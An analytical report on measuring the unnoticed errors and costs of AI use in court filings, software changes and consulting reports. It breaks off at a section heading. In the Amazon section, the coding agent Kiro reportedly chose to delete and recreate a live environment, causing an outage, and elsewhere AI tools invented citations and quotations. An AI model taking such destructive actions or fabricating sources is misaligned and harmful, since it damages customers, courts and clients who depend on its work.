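There is too little evidence to estimate the number of unnoticed errors from the amount of AI text in court filings. Shah and Levy's records cover about 4.5 million cases over some 21 years, or roughly 210,000 a year. If 18% of cases now begin with a complaint that contains AI text, that makes about 38,000 a year. Suppose 5% of those go on to include a fabricated citation, or 1,900 a year. Charlotin's list was growing by very roughly 800 US federal cases a year in early 2026, assuming the US and federal shares of the list had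 held steady. Courts would then be writing about more than 40% of the faulty cases. If 20% included a fabricated citation, there would be 7,600 faulty cases a year and courts would be writing about roughly one in nine.

The 5% and the 20% are guesses, and the detector's results don't favour either. Even with the right percentage, the calculation would leave out cases where a person wrote the complaint and used AI only for a later brief. So we can't use these figures even to put bounds on how many errors go unnoticed. We would also need to know the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabricated citation, measured by checking every citation in a random sample.

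In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. A sample of that size is enough to measure an overall rate. If ten of the thousand contained a fabricated citation, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The sample would be much less useful for comparing filings with and without AI, because only about 180 of the documents would contain AI text if they resembled the 2026 complaints. To calculate the detection rate of the court process, the auditors would also need to record which errors the court had already noticed and divide their number by the total number of errors the audit found.

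### Errors that the other side and the judge both missed

Some fabricated cases go unnoticed until after a court has cited them in a ruling. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court's order that had relied on apparently invented cases. The order seems to have been the first known ruling in which a judge sided with a party on the basis of such cases, according to Belanger (2025) in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The losing party pointed out the problem on appeal, so correcting it took a second set of briefs and three more judges.

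Judges and their staff also introduce errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes in them, and both later said that a member of staff had used AI. Charlotin's list includes a January 2026 decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, in which a judge had relied on AI and four of the cases cited were fabricated.

In the Georgia case and the two federal cases, someone affected by the ruling had a lawyer and a reason to read it closely. A ruling against someone who has no lawyer and can't afford an appeal may stand. The known examples are therefore weak evidence of how many such rulings there are.

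Even a court that suspects a problem may not pursue it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (2026), a federal court warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he develops, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case, one firm's lawyers used the AI model Grok to prepare a memorandum. The court then identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, as Charlotin records, and ordered an audit of past filings. Errors evidently cluster by person, so anyone who finds one should check the other work of whoever made it before sampling everyone else's at random.

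Corrections can also leave errors in place. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

A judge can even spread a fake case by exposing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous case of this kind, the judge attached an invented opinion to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis at first included the opinion's full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they removed the text and added disclaimers. The correction seems to have worked, since only one other court had cited the invented case by June 2026, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

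### Why counsel and court make poor searchers

Capture-recapture requires two searchers who work separately. Opposing counsel and the court both read a filing, but they don't meet this requirement because the court often learns of an error from counsel.

Suppose 100 filings contain a fabricated citation. Counsel notice 30 and tell the court about 20 of them. The court finds another 10 on its own, including one that counsel had noticed but not mentioned. Counsel and the court now each have a list of 30 filings, and 21 filings are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 30 × 30 / 21, or about 43 faulty filings, although the true number is 100.

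Nobody could compile a list of the bad citations that opposing lawyers spot, because a lawyer who spots one may decide that it isn't worth a motion, and no public record will then show that they saw it. Many lawyers don't check for them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation. The court declined to make the other side pay them anything, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications.

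Counsel and judges are also likely to miss the same errors, since both find an invented case more easily than a misleading account of a real one. AI may increase this overlap. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a dispute in which a judge removed the lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue. If each side asks a similar model whether the other's citations are sound, two checks may be little better than one.

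A court could get a usable estimate by having a law clerk and an outside librarian check the same random batch of filings without conferring until both had finished, though the estimate would still be a minimum.

### What the courts charged

Of the 50 entries from January 2026, only four recorded a fine or an order to pay costs, and only two gave an amount: $500 for a self-represented plaintiff and $7,000 for a lawyer. Eighteen recorded a warning. A few cases were still open, so some penalties may have followed.

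The larger sums are usually awards of the other side's legal fees. The lawyer who removed the quotation marks had to pay $2,500 himself. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for errors in three filings. Several other US awards from 2025 and 2026 exceed the $31,100 in *Lacey*, ranging from about $39,000 to $60,000. A lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150, which an expert described as the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

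UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an even more expensive case. The court imposed a $15,500 sanction and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. It also ordered local counsel to pay more than $14,000 of the defendants' fees and their out-of-state colleagues to pay more than $80,000.

A single case like that can account for most of an average. The two known amounts from January total $7,500, or $150 for each of the 50 entries. Adding one case at $109,500 raises the average to about $2,300, while the typical entry remains at zero.

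Losing an argument or a claim can cost more than the fine, but no court puts a figure on that loss. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes *Support Community v. MPH International*, in which the court allowed the defendant to refile its motion without the invented citations but not to replace them with new authorities. The defendant also had to pay for the plaintiff's work on the errors. If the motion then failed for lack of authority, the client's loss would not appear in any list of sanctions.

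The cost of court time is equally hard to see. We know what the special master's time cost in *Lacey* only because he billed for it. When a salaried judge spends two days looking for cases that don't exist, there is no bill, and the people whose own cases are delayed don't know why.

### Why a sanction is a bad measure of harm

Judges set sanctions partly by who made the error and how they behaved afterwards. New York state judges have not imposed big fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) describes a review of 23 cases in which lawyers were sanctioned. In many of them, the judge noted that admitting the use of AI was the simplest way to avoid or reduce the penalty. An opponent who spends ten hours searching for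 an invented case loses that time regardless of who cited it or whether they apologise.

Fee awards are a closer measure of the harm, because they are based on work that somebody had to do, but they still cover only part of that work. In *Lacey*, the defence recovered about a fifth of its fees.

Sanctioned errors are also a biased sample, because a court can punish only the errors that somebody caught, usually before anyone relied on them for long. An error that nobody catches leads to no fine and no time spent searching for the cited case, but it can lead a court to decide a case wrongly. Sanctions are therefore a reasonable guide to what a firm may have to pay after a court catches an error in its filing. To price the errors that pass unnoticed, the firm has to estimate what happens to the people who rely on them.

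### How well software checks citations

Few people check every citation by hand, partly because it is slow. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do it. They took 1,000 excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when hardly anyone could have drafted one with AI, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had made about real cases, most of them wrong. The resulting 1,300 items contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. The team set aside 390 items for the test.

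Each model could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. OpenAI's GPT-5, running in a program the team built to track which citations it had checked, was the best at finding errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's own Claude Code software, was most often right when it flagged an error.

| Kind of error | Share GPT-5 found | Share Claude Opus 4.8 found |
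|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation differs from the original | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flagged passages that were really wrong | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Wrong page numbers were hard to find partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Missing cases also caused false alarms. The test contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Opus 4.8 about 11%.

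The perfect score on non-existent cases is probably too favourable. To make sure that a citation was false, Liu and colleagues assigned it to a series of law reports that doesn't exist. A language model that invents a case will often cite a real series, which makes the reference look plausible. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, whereas the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so current software may do considerably better.

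About a quarter of the citations in the full set were faulty, far more than one would expect in ordinary briefs. If only 10 of 1,000 citations were faulty and the models performed as they did in the test, GPT-5 would find eight of the ten and raise roughly 400 false alarms. Opus 4.8 would find six and raise about 65. Someone about to file an important brief might accept 400 false alarms, since a missed error could lose the case.

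For an audit of many filings, the shorter list is more practical. A law librarian could look up about 70 flagged citations by hand, use seeded errors to estimate the share that the software misses, and correct the total to get the missing rate. The librarian would also need a baseline from briefs written before 2022. Liu and colleagues had assumed that their original briefs were sound, but the software found 17 errors in them. Most were wrong digits or misspelt names, which a supervisor might well let pass. One brief, however, attributed the words "so theoretical and broad" to a court that had written "so abstract and sweeping". A reader who found that misquotation in a brief filed today would probably blame AI.

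## Tracing defects in AI-written code to failures in use

Version-control systems such as Git store each change to a piece of software with its author and date, so a team can count its sound changes as well as its faulty ones. This should make software easier to study than court filings, but the record often doesn't show whether AI wrote a change, and it rarely shows which change caused an outage.

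### Following a change into use

A developer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits that colleagues and automated tests can check before someone merges it into the main code. To measure how many faulty changes escape, a team would:

1. Label every change at the time of writing, as the work of a person, of AI under a person's supervision, or of AI alone.
2. Keep the findings from review and testing. These count towards the draft error rate, not the escape rate.
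3. Follow every released change for the same period, such as ninety days.
4. Trace each outage, emergency repair and bug fix in that period to the change that introduced the fault, and have a developer confirm the link.
5. Divide the number of AI-written changes that caused a failure by the number released, and do the same for human changes of similar size and risk.

The follow-up period has to be the same for AI-written and human-written code because most AI-written code is recent. If the team compared all its code, the human code would have had years longer to fail, and AI would look better than it is. The result is still a minimum, because some faults come to light later and others, such as a slightly wrong total on an invoice, may never be fixed.

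### Missing labels and shared authorship

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* shows how much work the first step can take. The company, which sells software for monitoring other software, wanted to know how much of its code AI had written. Its engineers mostly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally adds a line to each saved change naming itself as co-author. One of the heaviest users had turned this off, so Git had no record of the 199 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that this engineer ran through Claude Code in 30 days.

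Honeycomb recovered labels for 474 of its 7,952 pull requests. For 245, merging had removed the co-author line. For another 117, someone had deleted the working copy that contained it. The other 112 came from engineers whose usage logs showed heavy use of Claude Code but whose Git records showed none. The company still regards its figures as minimums.

AI-written changes that lack a label are counted as human-written, which makes the comparison between the two groups less accurate. Suppose people write 1,000 changes, of which 4% cause a failure, and AI writes 1,000, of which 6% do. If 400 of the AI changes have no label and are otherwise typical, the human failure rate appears to be 4.6%, and the measured difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.4. If the unlabelled changes aren't typical, for example because the most experienced AI users switch the label off, the error could go in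 either direction.

Many changes also have no single author. A developer may describe what is needed, let AI write it, rewrite half of it and ask a second AI tool to check the result. Honeycomb's measured AI share was 95% by engineer, 63% by pull request and 75% by line of code, so a team has to choose a unit before it can measure how much AI wrote. A separate category for mixed work is better than labelling it all as either AI-written or human-written.

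### Blaming the right change

Researchers often automate the fourth step with a method called SZZ, which starts from a bug fix, finds the last earlier edit to each line the fix changed, and labels that edit as the source of the bug. Suppose a developer enters the wrong tax rate in March, an AI agent renames a variable on the same line in June, and somebody corrects the rate in July. SZZ may attribute the bug to the agent. SZZ also can't trace a bug when the fix only adds code the original author left out, because no existing lines were changed.

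*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects evidence on how often such methods go wrong. Changing the algorithm that compares two versions of a file alters SZZ's result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. About a third of bug reports are misclassified, so some changes counted as bug fixes don't fix bugs.

Linking changes by time alone is cruder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its developers to double their output. After adjustment for developer, month and size, developers followed an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they followed other pull requests. Follow-up pull requests that added features, which defects shouldn't affect, were also 4.8 points more common. The gap between the two effects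 was not statistically significant, so the developers seem to have been busier in general. The base rate for follow-up bug fixes was 45.5%, which suggests that many of them had nothing to do with the change before them.

AI can also look better than it is. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, checked who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If a coding agent's changes caused bugs in proportion to their number, the share of fixes that followed its changes should equal its share of all changes. The share of fixes was only 0.33 times the share of changes for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider.

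However, the method leaves out bugs that AI fixed. Suppose AI and people each make half the changes in a project and each cause 100 bugs. People fix 80 of their own bugs and 30 of AI's, and AI fixes the rest. Of the 110 fixes people make, 30 (27%) follow an AI change. Since AI made 50% of the changes, the ratio is 0.55, even though AI and people caused the same number of bugs.

The size of this bias depends on who maintains AI-written code, and the evidence on that conflicts. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most follow-up fixes to an agent's pull requests came from the same agent, while Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI had created. In Rahman and colleagues' own data, people also made most of the modifications.

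### More changes, and easier ones

In an invented example, a software team merges 1,000 changes a quarter, and 20 of them cause an incident. After the team adopts AI, its developers write 1,000 changes a quarter, 20 of which still cause an incident, and AI writes another 1,500.

| Kind of change | Human changes | Incidents | Rate | AI changes | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1,400 | 14 | 1.0% |
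| High risk | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |

There are now 40 incidents in 2,500 changes, so the incident rate has fallen from 2.0% to 1.6%, but users face twice as many incidents as before. AI's overall rate is lower than the developers' only because it gets mostly easy changes, and it fails twice as often as they do on each kind of change. If people had written AI's 1,500 changes, we would expect 10 incidents (1,400 × 0.5% + 100 × 3%). Half of the 20 extra incidents therefore come from AI's higher failure rate, and the other half come from the team making more changes.

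The bias would be reversed if developers gave AI the complicated jobs they preferred to avoid. To guard against both biases, the team should rate each task's risk before work starts, for example by whether it affects payments or customers' data. Matching finished changes by length is less reliable, because AI may write more code for the same job. In a small sample from the census of repositories, changes by OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human changes in the same projects. A team that compared 50-line changes might therefore be comparing a simple AI task with a harder human one.

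The comparison will also need a lot of data. With six incidents in 100 high-risk AI changes, the 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%, which includes the human rate of 3%. The team would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

Honeycomb's incident record shows how misleading a short period can be. The company had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024 and 32 in the first quarter of 2026, when it was merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests, so incidents per change appeared to have fallen by some 30%. In the second quarter it had 53 incidents with roughly the same output, after allowing for some unusual weeks, which put the rate about 15% above its 2024 level. With numbers this small, chance alone could have produced anything from about 22 to 45 incidents in the first quarter of 2026. Honeycomb concludes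 that incidents have grown roughly in line with the number of changes.

Other companies' output has grown too. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes, then reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Anthropic's merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to a company statement quoted in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026).

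Random assignment deals with the problem of unequal tasks. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Lijo reanalysed the 230 tasks for which METR recorded the time developers spent on fixes after review. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not. The difference of 5.2 minutes was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.6 to +12.1.

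The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. It also measured the repair of errors that reviewers had caught, so it can't show whether more errors got past them. But a company could use the same design today and track all the resulting code changes for ninety days.

### Review findings and survey answers

Several widely quoted figures about AI-written code do not measure defects that escape into released code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, found 1.7 times as many issues in 320 AI-assisted pull requests as in 150 human ones. These issues were found at review, so somebody had the chance to fix them before release.

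AI-written code can have more issues at review without causing more failures in use. Suppose AI drafts contain 17 issues for every 10 in human drafts, but reviewers miss 15% of the AI issues and 30% of the human ones. Then about 2.6 AI issues get past review for every 3 human ones. Reviewers may well look harder at AI code. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, in which 95% of developers said that knowing AI wrote the code changes how closely they review it.

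The headline figure from the survey by Qodo, which sells tools for checking code, is the share of organisations that had experienced at least one AI-related production incident. An organisation with one incident in 50,000 changes therefore counts the same as one with an incident every week. The polling company Censuswide conducted the survey in March 2026 and relied on respondents to decide which incidents were AI-related.

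Large organisations are more likely to have had at least one failure because they make more changes. Qodo reports that 40% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees had suffered a complete outage caused by AI-generated code, compared with 25% overall, and suggests that faster review without enough automated checking is part of the reason. That may be true, but the number of changes alone could produce the same pattern. If one AI-written change in 10,000 causes an outage, a company that makes 2,000 such changes has an 18% chance of at least one outage, and a company that makes 20,000 has an 86% chance.

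Lightrun's figure of 43%, for AI-written changes that need debugging in production, also comes from a survey by a seller of debugging tools. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, a monitoring company, in which technology leaders rated AI code as better than their own staff's when it was submitted but reported more trouble once it was running. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* reports that 78.6% of 322 Japanese engineers surveyed had experienced defects caused by AI code, though most engineers have presumably also experienced defects caused by colleagues' code. These surveys are reasonable evidence that people in many companies notice problems with AI code, but they don't provide the escape rate needed for a cost calculation.

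### Failure rates and the DORA surveys

Of the usual measures, those of DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, come closest to an escape rate. Its *change failure rate* is the share of deployments that fail. In 2024 DORA added a *rework rate*, the share of deployments that are unplanned and prompted by a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025).

Neither measure identifies who wrote the faulty code. Both also depend on how many changes go into one deployment. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of one change fails 1% of the time and a deployment of ten fails nearly 10% of the time. If a team uses AI to produce larger releases, its change failure rate could therefore rise even if its code gets no worse.

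*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which greater use of AI went with higher output and better product performance, but also with less stable delivery. Harvey and DeBellis argue that writing code faster exposes weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated testing. But the survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, since teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

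The size of the effect is hard to use in a budget. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 results are in standard deviations, which show how far respondents who use more AI differ from the average. A manager can't convert these figures into extra incidents per thousand changes.

The 2025 survey is also the latest. DORA will not run a survey this year or publish a 2026 report, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). Jennifer Riggins points out in her interview with Coelho that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an AI agent. The result therefore mostly describes tools that suggest code to a developer and may not apply to agents that write whole changes.

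Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which uses company telemetry from 22,000 developers, reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. It also reports 31% more pull requests merged without any review and 54% more bugs per developer, though the rise in bugs could partly reflect more code per developer.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), attributes nearly the same figure, 242%, to a DORA report on the return on investment in AI, so the two figures probably come from the same finding. The post adds that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. The two increases can't both describe the same set of pull requests. If incidents per pull request were 3.4 times as high and total incidents only 1.6 times as high, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet the post describes output as rising. The figures may be averages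 over different companies or teams. The post also gives a modelled change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, an increase of a fifth. This evidence doesn't justify using a tripled failure rate in a cost estimate.

### What happens to AI-written code after merging

Researchers have also followed individual changes through public repositories, which record what developers later altered. Popescu and colleagues looked at how soon developers changed the new code, as did Kraishan. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every added line and tried to establish why it changed. Rahman and colleagues then tested how much such results depend on the method.

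| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Changes by five agents and by people, followed for up to three weeks | Whether all the added lines were still intact | Human changes stayed intact more often, by a small margin |
| Kraishan | Agent and human pull requests, followed for 90 days | Later changes to the most heavily edited file, against human work in the same repositories | Developers changed some agents' code less often than human code, and other agents' code about as often |
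| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 | Agent and human lines in the same repository | Similar rate of change overall, but a 49% higher rate of changes to fix defects |
| Rahman and colleagues | 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 repositories | 88 analyses of the same lines | Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code; no reliable difference for the autonomous agent Devin |

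How long code lasts is only loosely related to whether it is correct. Developers change good code when a product grows, and a faulty line can stay in place for years because nobody has noticed it. The 49% is therefore the most relevant result for escaped errors. Xia and Miller also found that agent code introduced more security weaknesses, and that projects which merged more code without review had a larger maintenance burden from agent code. A security weakness may never lead to an actual failure, though.

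The 49% figure depends on which later changes Xia and Miller counted as fixes. They classified changes mainly with rules based on the wording of developers' messages, and used a language model for ambiguous cases. Such rules can misclassify a new design described as "fix layout" or a serious bug fix described as "update totals". Rahman and colleagues tested classification methods against 618 hand-assigned labels. Language models agreed with the human labellers about as well as two people agreed with each other, and keyword rules did much worse. In Rahman's data, the result about fixes changed depending on which classifier was used. Showing whether the 49% holds would require a large hand-checked sample from Xia and Miller's repositories.

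Rahman and colleagues also show that treating lines of code as independent evidence can make results look more certain than they are. When they treated Devin's code this way, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed it sooner than human code. But lines are not independent, since a single edit can replace thousands of them. After the team allowed for lines from the same repository being related, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when it shuffled the labels at random. *Will It Survive?* (2026) addresses a related problem by giving each pull request equal weight, so that a few enormous ones can't determine the result.

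All this evidence comes from open-source projects, and the agents studied are already becoming outdated. A company with its own incident records could trace defects better, because it could link a code change to an outage and not just to a later edit.

### Amazon's outages

Even with good records, people may disagree about whether AI caused a failure. In December 2025, customers in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. WIXX relays that Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the outage in mainland China.

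Amazon agrees about which service was interrupted and that only a single region was affected, but calls the event brief and extremely limited. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon does not address the reported deletion in its statement.

The change seems to have received very little checking. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reports that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

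These accounts are mostly compatible, because Kiro could have chosen to make the deletion and excessive permissions could have allowed it. To count the outage as an excess error caused by AI, we would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions make equally destructive changes by hand.

The Decoder reported that AWS employees also described a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

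*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, customers could not check out or see prices and account details for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

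An internal Amazon document, prepared for a meeting about the outages, listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that the reference had been removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to Roytburg, citing CNBC. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

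Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

The statement does not identify which incident this was, so we can't assume that bad AI advice caused the six-hour outage. It also doesn't include which tests and approvals the faulty deployment had passed, or how many orders Amazon lost. A retailer can estimate lost orders by comparing orders during the outage with those in the same hours of a normal day, then subtracting the purchases that customers made later.

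An organisation that records who wrote each change would attribute the wiki incident to a person, because AI only gave advice. If it recorded every use of AI instead, it would attribute the incident to AI, even though the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake without AI. It would help to record separately whether AI wrote the change, carried it out or advised on it.

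According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon told The Register that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", but it released no data that would let anyone check. To test that claim, outsiders would need the number of changes Amazon's engineers made with and without AI, grouped by risk, and the incidents each group caused.

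## Reconstructing the cost of faulty consulting reports

Consulting firms don't publish anything like a software team's record of changes, so there is no rate of faulty reports to multiply by a cost. But when the errors in one report become public, it is possible to reconstruct what they cost from letters, contracts, corrected versions and testimony. The account should answer the same questions for every incident:

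1. What was wrong, and which claim did each error support?
2. Which checks did the errors pass, and did anyone actually carry out those checks?
3. Who found the errors, and how?
4. How long was the detection lag, and how long did the correction take after that?
5. What did the authors repair, and who checked the repair?
6. What did anyone decide on the strength of the report, and would they have decided differently without the errors?
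7. Who paid, in money and in working hours?
8. What remains unknown?

The sixth question is usually the hardest to answer, and it can matter more to the total than all the others.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors (Newsday, 2025).

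Rudge became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a law professor at his own university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He alerted the media, and a journalist raised the errors with the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The public may have had less time to spot them, since ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, was still calling it a "new report" in August.

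Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. After finishing the review, its team used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the employment department and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

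The letter suggests that the firm needs a better check, but the apology suggests that it needs to make sure people do the existing one.

The department could also have caught the errors, but it accepted and published the report. It had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. In letters it released, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) disputed Deloitte's statement that the firm had told it what caused the errors. The department said that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI.

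Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review, and the department published a corrected version on 3 October. Deloitte had fixed the references, rewritten the court summary and disclosed its use of AI for the code analysis. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). Some of these may have been unrelated to AI, but the report did not reach its current form until seven months after its original date.

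Deloitte and the department both maintain that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations. The department has begun to act on the most urgent recommendations, and ACOSS used the report to call for an immediate end to the penalty system, but there is no public evidence that either relied on a false reference. By Deloitte's account, the tool formatted citations after the analysis was finished. If so, it can't have influenced the analysis, but only Deloitte has described that timing. Rudge was more concerned about the court case, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

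### What the refund does and doesn't measure

On 8 September the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including sales tax. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, finance officials later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587. The employment department confirmed to CFO Dive that it had received more than A$97,000. The refund was about 22% of the contract.

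A refund is a transfer. It makes Deloitte poorer and the government richer by the same amount, and uses up almost nothing in the process. The working hours that people spent on finding, discussing and correcting the errors are a real loss, because nobody can use them for anything else. No one has published a count of those hours, so the staff costs in this table are invented:

| Party | Cost of staff time | Effect of the refund | Net cost |
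|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | A$60,000 | +A$97,587 | A$157,587 |
| The department | A$25,000 | −A$97,587 | −A$72,587 |
| Rudge, journalists and others | A$5,000 | None | A$5,000 |
| Everyone together | A$90,000 | None | A$90,000 |

With these numbers, adding the refund to the lost time would give A$187,587, more than twice the true loss of A$90,000. Deloitte should still include the refund when calculating its own costs from the errors. The table shows a net gain for the department, but only if the corrected report is worth as much to it as the one it ordered.

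The cost of the errors also differs from the fee. If the report is sound once corrected, the department has most of what it paid for and mainly loses the time spent on repairs. If the report is useless, most of the fee might be wasted too. If the department changed the penalty system because of a false finding, the loss could be far larger than the A$440,000 fee. ACOSS says that hundreds of thousands of people have their payments suspended each quarter.

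A faulty report can do harm even when no client paid for it. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes. More than half of the titles in the report's source list did not match a real source. According to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, EY withdrew the report and said it was unconnected to any client work. By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried an article that referred to it.

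Damage to a firm's reputation needs a separate entry, because the firm may lose future work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Australia's finance department was reviewing whether to keep Deloitte on its list of approved suppliers. If a contract goes to a rival that does the work equally well, most of Deloitte's loss is the rival's gain, and the overall loss is only the cost of switching.

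Clients don't always leave, though. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports that Canada's federal government kept its contract after errors came to light in a second Deloitte report.

### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

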